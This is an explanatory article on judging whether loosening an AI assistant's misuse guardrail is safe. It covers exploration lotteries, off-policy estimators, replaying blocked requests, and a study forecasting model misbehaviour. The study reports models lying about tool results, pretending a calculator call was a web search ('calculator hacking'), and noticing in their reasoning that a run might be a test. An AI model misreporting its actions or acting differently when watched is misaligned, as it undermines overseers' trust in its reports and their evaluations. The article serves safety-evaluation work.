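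A more believable assumption is that the harm rate never falls as the score rises. The rate in the band would then be at least 0.4%, and the new rule would add at least 48 harmful requests a day. That would raise the team's daily total by about half or more, an increase that neither of the two simplest replays suggested. The assumption doesn't lower the maximum, and it would fail if the classifier gave high scores to some large harmless topic, such as routine security debugging.

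### Reading the trend at the threshold

Requests that score 0.499 and 0.501 are probably very similar, even though the old rule treated them differently. Economists rely on this kind of similarity in regression discontinuity studies, which compare cases just either side of a cutoff.

Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, built an off-policy estimator on the same idea. For each case, they average the old rule's propensity over a small neighbourhood of similar cases. The average is one half exactly at a threshold, even though the rule is deterministic. They use the cases near the threshold to estimate the difference in outcomes between the two actions, then assume that this difference is the same everywhere.

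Narita and colleagues applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers got a coupon. The method predicted that offering the coupon to more customers would bring in more revenue than the coupons cost. For the assistant, assuming a constant difference means a harm rate of 0.4% throughout the band, or 48 added harmful requests a day. A constant rate is implausible if the score predicts harm at all. Narita and colleagues say that, without the assumption of a constant difference, their estimate may still suit a new rule that moves the boundary only slightly.

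The slope at the threshold adds some information. In *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, Dong and Lewbel (2015) compare the trends on the two sides of a cutoff to estimate how a programme's effect would change if the cutoff moved slightly. They studied a Massachusetts scholarship that waived tuition at the state's public colleges for students above a certain test score. Its effect on whether students chose a public college declined as scores rose, so the effect at the existing cutoff was a poor guide to the effect on students far from it.

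For the assistant, extending the slope from just below the threshold gives an average harm rate of 0.6% in the band, or 72 added harmful requests a day. The true number is 240, because the harm rate climbs faster above 0.5 than below it. The same calculation is much more reliable for a small change, because the harm rate has little room to depart from a straight line over a short distance. For example, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.51 would allow about 600 more requests a day, of which a predicted 2.5 would be harmful.

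Even then, the relationship between score and effect has to stay the same when the cutoff moves, which Dong and Lewbel call local policy invariance. This condition would not hold if users reworded their requests to suit the new cutoff.

### Borrowing outcomes from a more lenient rule

A company that has used several thresholds may already have some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the assistant had applied a threshold of 0.6 to a random half of its users. From those users' logs, the company could estimate that the lower half of the band contains about 60 harmful requests a day across all traffic. The outcomes of the 6,000 requests in the upper half would still be unknown, so the new rule would add between about 60 and 6,060 harmful requests a day.

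Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning under Selective Labels with Data from Heterogeneous Decision-makers*, calculate ranges like this for each decision-maker and keep the tightest limits. To get a single number instead, they need a further condition on what the decision-makers knew but the records omit. The condition is met if, for example, this hidden information influences every decision-maker in the same way. Chen, Li and Mao consider this a strong assumption that may often fail. Contraction, the method developed for bail decisions, doesn't impose such a condition, so its single figures tend to be biased.

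Groups with different thresholds are rarely formed at random. Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai (2022), in *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs*, allow for this by assuming only that the difference between two groups changes gradually with the score. They applied their method to a Colombian student loan programme whose test-score cutoffs varied by region. They found new regional cutoffs that would raise the share of students going on to higher education, even in the worst case, though the estimated gains were small.

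The paper's November 2026 revision limits new cutoffs to the range between the lowest and highest existing ones. Below the lowest cutoff, no group in any region received the loan, so there are no outcomes to base an estimate on. Likewise, a company whose most lenient product uses a threshold of 0.6 has no outcomes for judging a threshold of 0.7.

Companies that offer a looser rule usually reserve it for vetted customers. A penetration tester and an anonymous user may send requests with the same score but very different intentions. If the gap between vetted and anonymous users widens suddenly at high scores, the assumption of gradual change fails at the scores where the team most needs it.

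### Loosening only where the worst case is acceptable

In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) use these ranges to choose a rule. For each candidate, they calculate the worst performance consistent with the data and a stated assumption, then choose the rule whose worst case is best. Because the old rule is always a candidate and its performance is already on record, the chosen rule does at least as well as the old one, as long as the assumption holds.

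Suppose the assistant's team assumes that the harm rate rises by at most 3 percentage points for each 0.1 of score. It gives each answer to a harmless request 1 point and must decide how many points to subtract for each harmful answer. With a penalty of 20 points, the worst-case calculation supports a threshold of about 0.645. With a penalty of 50, the threshold falls to about 0.55. With a penalty of 250 or more, the team shouldn't loosen the rule at all, because the 0.4% harm rate at the existing threshold is already too high.

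The researchers found the same pattern in 1,891 real cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a fixed points system flags arrested people who seem likely to commit a new violent crime. When they rated the harm of such a crime low enough, the method could safely put some people in a lower risk class, but when they rated it high, the method returned the existing rule. For a separate recommendation about cash bail, the data were too noisy to support any change.

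A cautious method also gives up some benefit. In a small numerical example in the same paper, the safe rule improved results by 2.5%, while the best possible rule would have improved them by 4.2%. For a guardrail against catastrophic misuse, where one harm could outweigh thousands of false positives, a method like this will nearly always keep the old rule.

### New methods for rules without randomness

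Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to extend off-policy evaluation to deterministic rules, which always make the same decision in the same situation. Tamano names safety constraints and hard eligibility rules as common reasons for missing overlap. He addresses this by calculating propensities from an earlier situation instead of the current one.

Suppose the old rule allowed 90% of requests from users whose previous request was about network scanning, and the new rule would allow 99%. Each allowed request then gets a weight of 99/90, or 1.1, and no propensity is zero. But the weights only increase the contribution of requests the old rule already allowed, so a model still has to predict the harm from the ones it blocked. The method gives the right answer if the model's error doesn't vary with the current request among cases with the same previous request and action. For a guardrail, the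 model would have to be as accurate for a request that scores 0.6 as for one that scores 0.1.

Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback*, study selective labels in decisions such as loans, and allow approvals to depend on unrecorded information. Their method requires a "shadow variable", which is related to the outcome but doesn't influence the decision once the outcome and the other recorded facts are fixed. Their example is a job candidate's age, which may be related to performance but shouldn't affect hiring. The method could help with incomplete logs, but it also assumes that every kind of case had some chance of approval, which isn't true under a fixed threshold.

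Tanaka and colleagues use the randomness in users' behavior instead. Even when a shop always shows the same ranking, customers click different products. The researchers weight each purchase by how much more likely a click on that product would be under the new ranking than under the old one. In experiments with fully deterministic rankings, their estimator was much less biased than the standard ones. The method requires that any product users might click under the new ranking had some chance of being clicked under the old one. A blocked answer doesn't meet this requirement, because the user never sees it.

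The most promising approach for a company with several products is to use logs from a product where it did explore. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) combines logs from similar settings, such as different hospitals or countries. It divides the expected outcome into a part that similar settings share and a part specific to each one. Importance weighting on the combined logs estimates the shared part, and a model estimates the specific part. On data from a real recommendation system, this method outperformed the existing estimators, especially when the target setting had few records and many untried actions.

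An AI company could let through a random 1% of the band in its coding tool and use the results to judge a looser rule for its chatbot. The estimate would be wrong if the model's errors differed between the two products. If attackers preferred the chatbot, requests with the same scores might be harmful 1% of the time in the coding tool but 2% of the time in the chatbot. The company would then expect 120 more harmful requests a day when the true increase would be 240. It couldn't detect the mistake from the chatbot's logs unless it let some blocked requests through there too.

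## How much blocked traffic must be let through on purpose?

If the invented assistant's team let through a random 1% of requests in the newly allowed band, it could learn within about a week that the new rule would more than double the daily harm. Estimating the increase to within 20% would take about six weeks and produce around 100 harmful answers. Ruling out a severe event that happens once a month would take decades at the 1% rate. Exploration traffic is the name for requests that a guardrail lets through at random with a known probability. The main objection to it is that the company answers requests its own classifier has flagged.

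### Stripe's lottery for blocked payments

Stripe had no outcomes for the payments that its fraud filter blocked. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Michael Manapat, who managed a product group there, described a filter that blocks every payment with a fraud score above 50. A business complains that the filter is turning away good customers, and someone suggests raising the limit to 70.

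The first remedy was a flat lottery that gave every payment scoring above 50 a 5% chance of going through anyway. In Manapat's made-up example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50, and the lottery lets through 5,000 of them. If 4,000 of those are fraudulent, Stripe can infer about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50, so the filter catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Fraud is much rarer in practice, at about one payment in 1,000, according to Stripe's *How we built it*.

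The second design replaced the flat 5% with a propensity that falls as the score rises. Many payments that score 51 get through, fewer at 60 and fewer still at 80. At 100, the chance may be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. For each payment, the software draws a random number and allows the payment if the number is below its propensity. It then logs the score, the propensity, the decision under the original rule and the actual decision. The weights in the inverse-propensity formula come from the logged propensities.

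Stripe can use this log to test any number of proposed rules, whereas a live comparison covers only the rules it runs. The lottery also improves the training data for later models. As Manapat explained in the abstract of an earlier talk, a new model trained without the lottery would mostly learn to detect the kinds of fraud that the old one missed.

### Why the sloping lottery is better value

Manapat argued for the second design on the grounds that a good model's score of 100 leaves little doubt about whether a payment is fraudulent, while a score of 51 leaves a lot. If a payment has a chance q of being fraudulent, the variance of its outcome is q(1 − q), and letting it through causes q frauds on average. The variance per fraud is therefore 1 − q, which roughly measures how much uncertainty each fraud resolves. It is 0.5 for a payment with a 50% chance of fraud and 0.01 for one with a 99%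 chance, so by this measure the same amount of fraud yields 50 times as much information near the threshold.

Returns diminish as the sample grows, so the propensities shouldn't differ by a factor of 50. If Stripe estimates the fraud rate separately at each score, the best propensity is proportional to √(1 − q), where q is the fraud risk. That makes the propensity about seven times as high at a 50% risk as at a 99% risk.

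The second design also concentrates on payments that a new rule might treat differently. If the limit rises from 50 to 70, Stripe will still block a payment that scores 100, so learning its outcome doesn't help decide whether to raise the limit. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a review from Booking.com, similarly describes exploration that favours transactions with a low expected cost or an uncertain outcome.

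For the invented assistant, nearly all the benefit comes from leaving out the highest-scoring requests. A flat 1% lottery over all 20,000 blocked requests would let through 80 a day that scored 0.7 or more. If 10% of those were harmful, the assistant would give eight harmful answers a day to learn about requests that the new rule would block anyway. Restricting the lottery to the band would leave 2.4 harmful answers a day.

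Within the band, a sloping propensity has little statistical advantage, because most requests are harmless at every score. The cautious lottery in the earlier example, which let through few requests from the upper half, cut harmful answers from 2.4 a day to about 1.3, but raised the standard error from 28 to 78. A flat lottery that let through 0.55% of the whole band could have cut harmful answers by the same amount with a standard error of 38. A steep slope makes sense for the assistant only if harm at scores near 0.7 is more severe, not just more common.

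Manapat saw the same noise at Stripe. The company tracked the filter's accuracy over a rolling 90-day window, and the figures jumped whenever a payment with a weight of 10,000 entered or left the window.

He also warned against drawing a new random number for every payment. A fraudster whose card is declined will try again, so the attempts aren't independent. His solution was to treat each checkout session as one unit and allow or block all of it. The assistant needs a similar rule. If every message had a separate 1% chance of being let through, someone who sent the same blocked request 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Drawing once per account would prevent that, but people could still open more accounts.

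### How well exploration predicted live tests at Adyen

Adyen, another payments company, has compared estimates from exploration traffic with live results. Its system adjusts how it submits a payment to make the customer's bank more likely to approve it. It usually picks the adjustment its model rates highest, but picks at random for a small share of traffic, so the probability of each choice is known.

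Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, used this traffic to estimate the results of a year's A/B tests, which compare two versions on randomly chosen live traffic. Estimates from the inverse-propensity estimator and its self-normalised version both had a correlation above 0.8 with the live results every week. A model's predictions alone correlated negatively with the live results, and the doubly robust estimator, which relies on the same model, had a correlation of around zero. Egg suspects that the model was poor. For a guardrail, this is a reason to trust randomised outcomes over a model's predictions about blocked requests.

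But estimates can correlate highly with the true figures and still be too high or too low. If every estimate were half the true figure, the correlation would be perfect. Adyen mainly wants to know which version is better, while a guardrail team needs to know how many harmful answers to expect.

Adyen also had far more data, and the noise in its estimates mostly disappeared after a million transactions. At 120 requests a day, the assistant's lottery would take almost 23 years to collect a million requests, and about 20,000 of them would be harmful. Even in payments, random choices can cost too much. *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing* (Vangara and Egg, 2024) describes choosing among all options with equal probability as impractical for many applications because it so often picks a bad one.

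Egg uses the estimates to choose which versions to A/B test, not to replace the tests. Live tests at Adyen were slow, and 58% of them were flat or inconclusive. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) also describes offline evaluation as a preliminary screen, because it is much less accurate than a live test. Adyen worries more about discarding a good version than keeping a bad one, since a later test will catch the bad one. A guardrail team has more to fear from keeping a bad version, because the later test would expose people to the harm.

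### How many harmful answers an estimate costs

If 2% of the requests in the band are harmful, letting through a random 1% of the band admits 120 requests a day, about 2.4 of them harmful. The estimate's precision depends mainly on how many harmful requests get through. With k of them, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate. A 95% interval of plus or minus 20% therefore requires about 100 harmful requests, whatever share of the band the team lets through.

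| Share of the band let through | Requests a day | Harmful answers a day | Days to reach 100 harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12 | 0.24 | 417 |
| 1% | 120 | 2.4 | 42 |
| 5% | 600 | 12 | 8 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 24 | 4 |

A larger lottery produces the same estimate sooner, with the same total harm. But a smaller one gives the team more time to notice if the band is more harmful than expected. If the band turned out to be 20% harmful, a 10% lottery would produce 240 harmful answers on the first day, compared with 24 for a 1% lottery.

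The team may not need a precise estimate. Suppose it will reject the new rule if the rule would add enough harmful answers to double the current 98 a day. In a week, the 1% lottery lets through 840 requests, about 17 of them harmful. With 17, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the added harm is about 155 a day, so the team can reject the rule. If reviewers had found only two, the corresponding upper bound would have been 90 a day, and the team could have ruled out a doubling.

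These figures depend on accurate labels. Even at a low rate, false alarms could outnumber the real harms, so every apparent harm needs to be checked again.

### What a month without a severe event proves

Most of the 2.4 daily harms might be minor, such as help with a crude phishing email. Suppose the team also worries about severe events, such as a working attack on a hospital, and sees none in 3,600 requests. The "rule of three" gives the highest plausible rate of such events.

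If each request has a probability p of causing a severe event, the chance of seeing none in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a new procedure, and credited it to Hanley. They use it when n is above 30.

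For the assistant, 3/3,600 is one in 1,200. The band has 12,000 requests a day, so a month in which reviewers find no severe events can't rule out 10 a day under the new rule. If reviewers recognise only half of severe events, the upper limit rises to 20 a day.

To rule out even a rate of one severe event a day, the team would need 36,000 clean requests, or 300 days of the 1% lottery. To rule out a rate of one every 30 days, it would need 1,080,000 clean requests, which would take about 25 years with the lottery or 90 days if the whole band were let through.

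The upper bound isn't an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious guess can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with what the analyst already knows. When there are no events, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. A Bayesian analyst who starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would, after the clean month, expect 3.3 severe events a day. The Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" starting point, gives 1.7. A team with evidence from expert testing or past incidents should base its starting assumption on that evidence instead.

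### What theory says about the best exploration

*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies which cases to accept when only acceptance reveals the outcome. In its model, an accepted case scores 1 − c if it turns out well and −c if it turns out badly, and a rejected case scores 0. If c is 0.98, one harmful answer cancels the gain from 49 harmless ones, so answering a group of similar requests breaks even when 2% of them are harmful.

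The best policy is to accept such a group as long as its estimated harm rate stays below a limit, which starts above 2%. Accepting a somewhat riskier group can be worthwhile at first because the outcomes may show that it is safe enough to keep accepting. Each new label leaves less to learn, so the limit falls towards 2%. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the policy stops accepting the group permanently, because no new outcomes arrive to change the estimate. In experiments that included lending and criminal justice data, Wei reported that this approach did consistently better than existing methods when cases fell into a fixed set of groups.

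How much blocked traffic to let through depends on how much future decisions matter. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, proved that if distant decisions count as much as immediate ones, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting. A company that rewrites its classifier every month has less reason to explore, because what it learns soon goes out of date.

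Starting lenient and tightening later is the opposite of what most safety teams would do. It works in Wei's model because the loss from any single mistake is at most c, so later gains can make up for early losses. But one catastrophic answer from an assistant could do more harm than the gains from allowing the band would ever make up for.

In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) study a different goal, estimating a proposed rule's performance as accurately as possible from a fixed number of observations. If nothing is known about the proposed rule or the outcomes, choosing every action with equal probability gives the best protection against the worst case. If both are known, the best probability for each action is proportional to the chance that the proposed rule takes it multiplied by the square root of its expected reward.

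Choosing carefully what to try can greatly reduce the data needed. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 spread evenly. A guardrail has much less to gain because it has only two options, allow or block.

Douglas and colleagues proved that when a rule always makes the same choice in the same situation, the best way to collect data on it is to run the rule itself. The assistant's new rule always allows the band, so the statistically ideal lottery would let through 100% of it. This result ignores the harm done while collecting data. Their examples involve rewards, such as a listener playing a recommended song, where choosing high-reward actions more often improves both the estimate and the service. If the outcome is harm, the same method would choose the most harmful actions more often.

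Other researchers limit how far randomising can lower expected performance. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) seeks the most informative way to randomise that keeps expected performance above a set fraction of the current rule's performance. In *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024) minimise the noise in an estimate under a similar constraint, and criticise earlier designs for lacking one.

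A guardrail team can calculate what share of the band to let through by dividing the number of harmful answers it will tolerate by the number it thinks the band contains. If it tolerates 2.4 a day and suspects a harm rate of 2%, it can let through 1% of the band. At a suspected rate of 10%, it can let through only 0.2%. The team doesn't know the rate yet, so it should start with a pessimistic guess and raise the share as outcomes come in, logging the propensity each time.

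### Is it acceptable to permit harm in order to measure it?

In a month, the 1% lottery would produce about 72 harmful answers to requests that the guardrail would otherwise have stopped. Tax and colleagues report that e-commerce companies commonly approve a fixed share of transactions for this purpose, but they say that "needing to purposefully let a share of fraud go through" has a high cost. A payments company can refund fraud victims, but a refund wouldn't recover data stolen with an assistant's help, and the person whose data was stolen never agreed to take part in an experiment.

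The best defence of exploration is that the team might otherwise launch the new rule, which would add 240 harmful answers a day. The lottery adds 72 in total, fewer than a third of what the rule would add in one day. If the team would have launched the rule because a replay predicted 1.2 extra harms a day, exploring first prevents far more harm than it causes. But if the team would have kept the old rule, the lottery adds 72 harmful answers that would not otherwise have been given. The only benefits are then what the team learns and about 3,500 useful answers to people whom the guardrail would have blocked by mistake.

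A harm budget can limit the damage. Manapat gives the example of a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 of fraud a month, a budget Stripe would spend mostly near the threshold. *SaVeR* (2024) describes a mathematical version, in which an algorithm explores only while some of its safety budget remains and otherwise returns to the existing policy. The assistant's team could stop the lottery after 20 harmful answers, a limit it would reach in about eight days.

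A budget works only if the team sees the harm in time. Card holders, for example, can take weeks or months to dispute a payment. If the assistant's reviewers took ten days to label an answer, about 24 more harmful answers would go out after the twentieth, more than doubling the planned damage. A budget also can't limit how severe the next harmful answer will be. And a lottery that stops after eight days gives even less evidence about rare disasters than one that runs for a month.

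Restricting the lottery to vetted users, such as security professionals whose identities the company has checked, makes harm less likely and easier to trace. It also shows whether the newly allowed answers help the people who complained about false positives. But anonymous users' requests still have a propensity of zero. If 0.2% of vetted users' requests in the band are harmful, applying that rate to everyone predicts 24 added harms a day instead of 240.

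Choosing individual requests that look safe is no better. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that when investigators choose which claims to examine, learning can be inconsistent, meaning the estimate may never settle on the truth however many claims they examine.

The safest substitute is regeneration, in which the team grades the answers but never delivers them. Because the user still sees a refusal, the team can cover all 12,000 requests in the band each day instead of 120.

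Sampling one answer per request can miss a danger, because a model may respond differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, then uses those estimates to forecast the worst case among new requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 has more than a 10% chance of producing a severely harmful answer. The chance of at least one such request among a day's 12,000 is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰⁰, or about 70%. The paper tested its forecasts on 7,725 requests, made by paraphrasing each of 309 originals 25 times. It used 30% of the requests to predict the risk in the rest, and the predictions were reliable.

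*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extends forecasts to deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test set. These forecasts account only for growth in the number of requests and assume that future users will ask much the same things as past ones.

When an answer isn't delivered, the logs also can't record what the user would have done next. In exploration traffic, the user receives the answer, so the rest of the conversation is available, and sometimes a later abuse report.

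A team could combine the two methods by grading each answer in the 1% lottery before delivery and withholding the most dangerous ones. It would then observe what users do with the milder answers, but it would have to rely on the grader's judgement for the withheld ones, where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Where exploration is unacceptable

Exploration is hardest to defend when one bad outcome is irreversible and affects many people, as with help to make a biological weapon. A sample large enough to be reassuring would be too large to be safe. Even three million clean requests would leave an upper bound of one disaster per million, and if the true rate were that high, letting that many through would cause three disasters on average. A harm budget doesn't help, because the first disaster would exceed any budget a company could justify.

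Letting blocked requests through at random is also unacceptable where the answer itself is illegal, such as sexual images of children. It is hard to justify where the company has no way to find out what happened, because the company would be permitting harm without measuring it.

The team can remove these subjects from the lottery before the draw. Their propensity is then zero, so the lottery's results can't justify allowing them later. If the assistant's team leaves biology out, a good result supports loosening the rule for the remaining requests while still blocking biology at 0.5.

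## Does regenerating the model's answers fix the replay?

Regenerating answers fills the largest gap in a guardrail's logs. Unlike a court or a lender, an AI company can revisit a case it turned down by running its model on the blocked request and reading the answer. OpenAI has tested this kind of replay on about 1.3 million conversations, and half of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate it later measured. The method reveals much less about what people would do with the new answers or who would start asking for them.

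### The case for replay

For the invented assistant, regenerating the answers would let the team measure the number of harmful answers a day, instead of only placing it between 98 and 12,098. The team wouldn't need to make random exceptions to the old rule or guess how harm rises with the risk score.

In 30 days the team could test all 360,000 requests in the newly allowed band. If graders found no severe answers, the rule of three would give an upper limit of three severe answers a month. After a month of the 1% lottery with no severe answers, the limit would be ten a day.

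Because the team grades answers instead of requests, it also won't count a dangerous request that the model refuses or gets wrong.

Another advantage is that models rarely recognise replayed conversations as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9%.

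### How OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour

Williams and colleagues' procedure, Deployment Simulation, starts with a uniform random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic. The sample excludes Enterprise accounts, developers' traffic, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. For each sampled message, the researchers delete everything that comes after it in the conversation.

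The procedure also includes an automated audit for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking" before release. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

The study covered GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with traffic from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of the 20 categories were kinds of disallowed content, such as help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing facts and lying about tool results. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before they looked at the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the model came out. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight.

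### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 30 per 100,000 replies, for example, a typical forecast would be 20 or 45.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at the 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had ever failed the extremism prompts, so they couldn't show a change. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

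The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, but its average score was about the same. The table shows some of the misbehavior rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
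| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The score measures how improbable a forecast made the real result. For a forecast p and a real rate r, the penalty per reply is:

penalty = −[r × ln p + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

Because the first term grows with r, a few common misbehaviours dominate the average. The simulation's success in predicting lies about tools almost exactly cancelled its failure in predicting fabricated facts. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, where the forecast was 21 times too low and predicted a fall instead of a rise. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

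The "no change" forecast did well partly because many rates hardly moved between the two models. The simulation beat it in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those categories are more relevant to a guardrail, because a team that loosens one expects a large change in what the assistant answers. For the newly allowed band, forecasting "no change" means assuming that no harmful answers will get through, which is the error that replay is supposed to correct.

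However, eight of the 11 forecasts for disallowed content in GPT-5.4 were too low. Added together, the forecasts came to 222 labels per 100,000 replies, while the real total was 312. If a company decided whether to loosen a guardrail using forecasts that were usually too low, it would approve some changes that it should have rejected.

The method's detection limit is about one in 200,000 messages, and the researchers sampled roughly that many conversations from each of the three earlier models. A team can lower the limit by regenerating more answers. But only 12,000 requests a day fall in the newly allowed band, so collecting 200,000 takes almost 17 days.

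### Software errors and changes in traffic

A forecast can go wrong because the test environment differs from the live product, or because people send the new model different requests. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran one more simulation after GPT-5.4's release. They had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to its own real traffic, which gave a simulated rate on the right requests. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

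forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ simulated rate on new traffic) × (simulated rate on new traffic ÷ real rate)

The first ratio isolates the effect of using old requests, and the second isolates the effect of the test environment. Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, the simulation gives 10 on the new traffic, and the original forecast was 20. The test environment made the estimate too low by a factor of three, but the old requests doubled it. These errors partly cancelled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of only 1.5.

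In the study, the test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. This finding supports replay, since engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

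A guardrail team can check its test environment before changing anything, because the model stays the same. The assistant's team could regenerate answers to some of the 980,000 requests a day that the old rule allows, then compare the share its grader flags with the share it flags among the real answers. If the two shares differ, the test environment is probably at fault. The team can't check the effect of changed traffic this way, because nobody has yet sent a request under the new rule. Williams and colleagues could measure that effect only because GPT-5.4 was already in use.

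They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes that OpenAI made to the models' instructions. The researchers concluded that sampling only the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

### A test with old public conversations

WildChat is a harsher test of changed traffic because its conversations are two to three years older than the traffic OpenAI wanted to predict. Volunteers had used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to let researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right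 63.9% of the time.

The loss of accuracy is surprisingly small for such old data, which suggests that a model's misbehaviour in ordinary chat depends more on the model than on the exact mix of questions. Outside researchers, who can't see a company's logs, can therefore use such data to roughly check its models.

The forecasts were much less accurate for some kinds of misbehaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the six categories most closely connected with agents, which carry out tasks using tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, so such problems had few chances to arise.

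Allowed traffic may likewise lack the kinds of requests that a hacking guardrail blocks. Even recent logs of ordinary coding questions include few of the long network attacks that a looser rule might permit. Regenerating answers to the blocked requests helps, but those requests include only what people attempted while the old rule was in force.

### From a new model to a looser rule

None of these studies tested Deployment Simulation on a change of guardrail. Williams and colleagues replaced the model and left users' options largely as they were. They warn that their results aren't evidence of robustness to "any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model offers its users. A looser guardrail is such a change for someone whose requests the old rule always blocked. An attacker who learns that a topic is now allowed may send requests that appear nowhere in the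 old logs.

Sheahan and Carroll also kept the same full safety system running for both the simulated and the real replies, so their comparison covers only the harm that got past it. A team loosening a guardrail needs to forecast replies that the safety system used to stop, and it has no real replies of that kind to check against.

Copying OpenAI's sampling rules would also leave a gap, because Williams and colleagues excluded requests with attached files and requests sent through developers' own software. A guardrail may block a request because of its attached file, and many of the riskiest requests may come through developers' software. A team that excluded the same traffic might forecast ordinary chat accurately but miss most of the harm.

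Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because each step depends on the results of the previous one. To simulate coding agents at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues used a second model to invent the results of tool calls. At first, a judge that compared simulated runs with real ones mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original run, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A guardrail team would lack some of that material. For example, if the old rule stopped an agent before it scanned a network, there is no record of what the scan would have found.

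OpenAI used the method again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, simulating 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge mistook a simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% for the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about use inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose traffic differs.

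Even a perfect simulation would count only harmful answers, not the harms they cause. Of the 240 harmful answers a day that the new rule would add, some would go to people who never use them or who could have found the same instructions elsewhere. A single answer might also end up in a tool that hundreds of criminals share. To estimate how many harms the added answers would cause, the team needs evidence from outside the chat, such as abuse reports and investigations.

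### Errors by the graders

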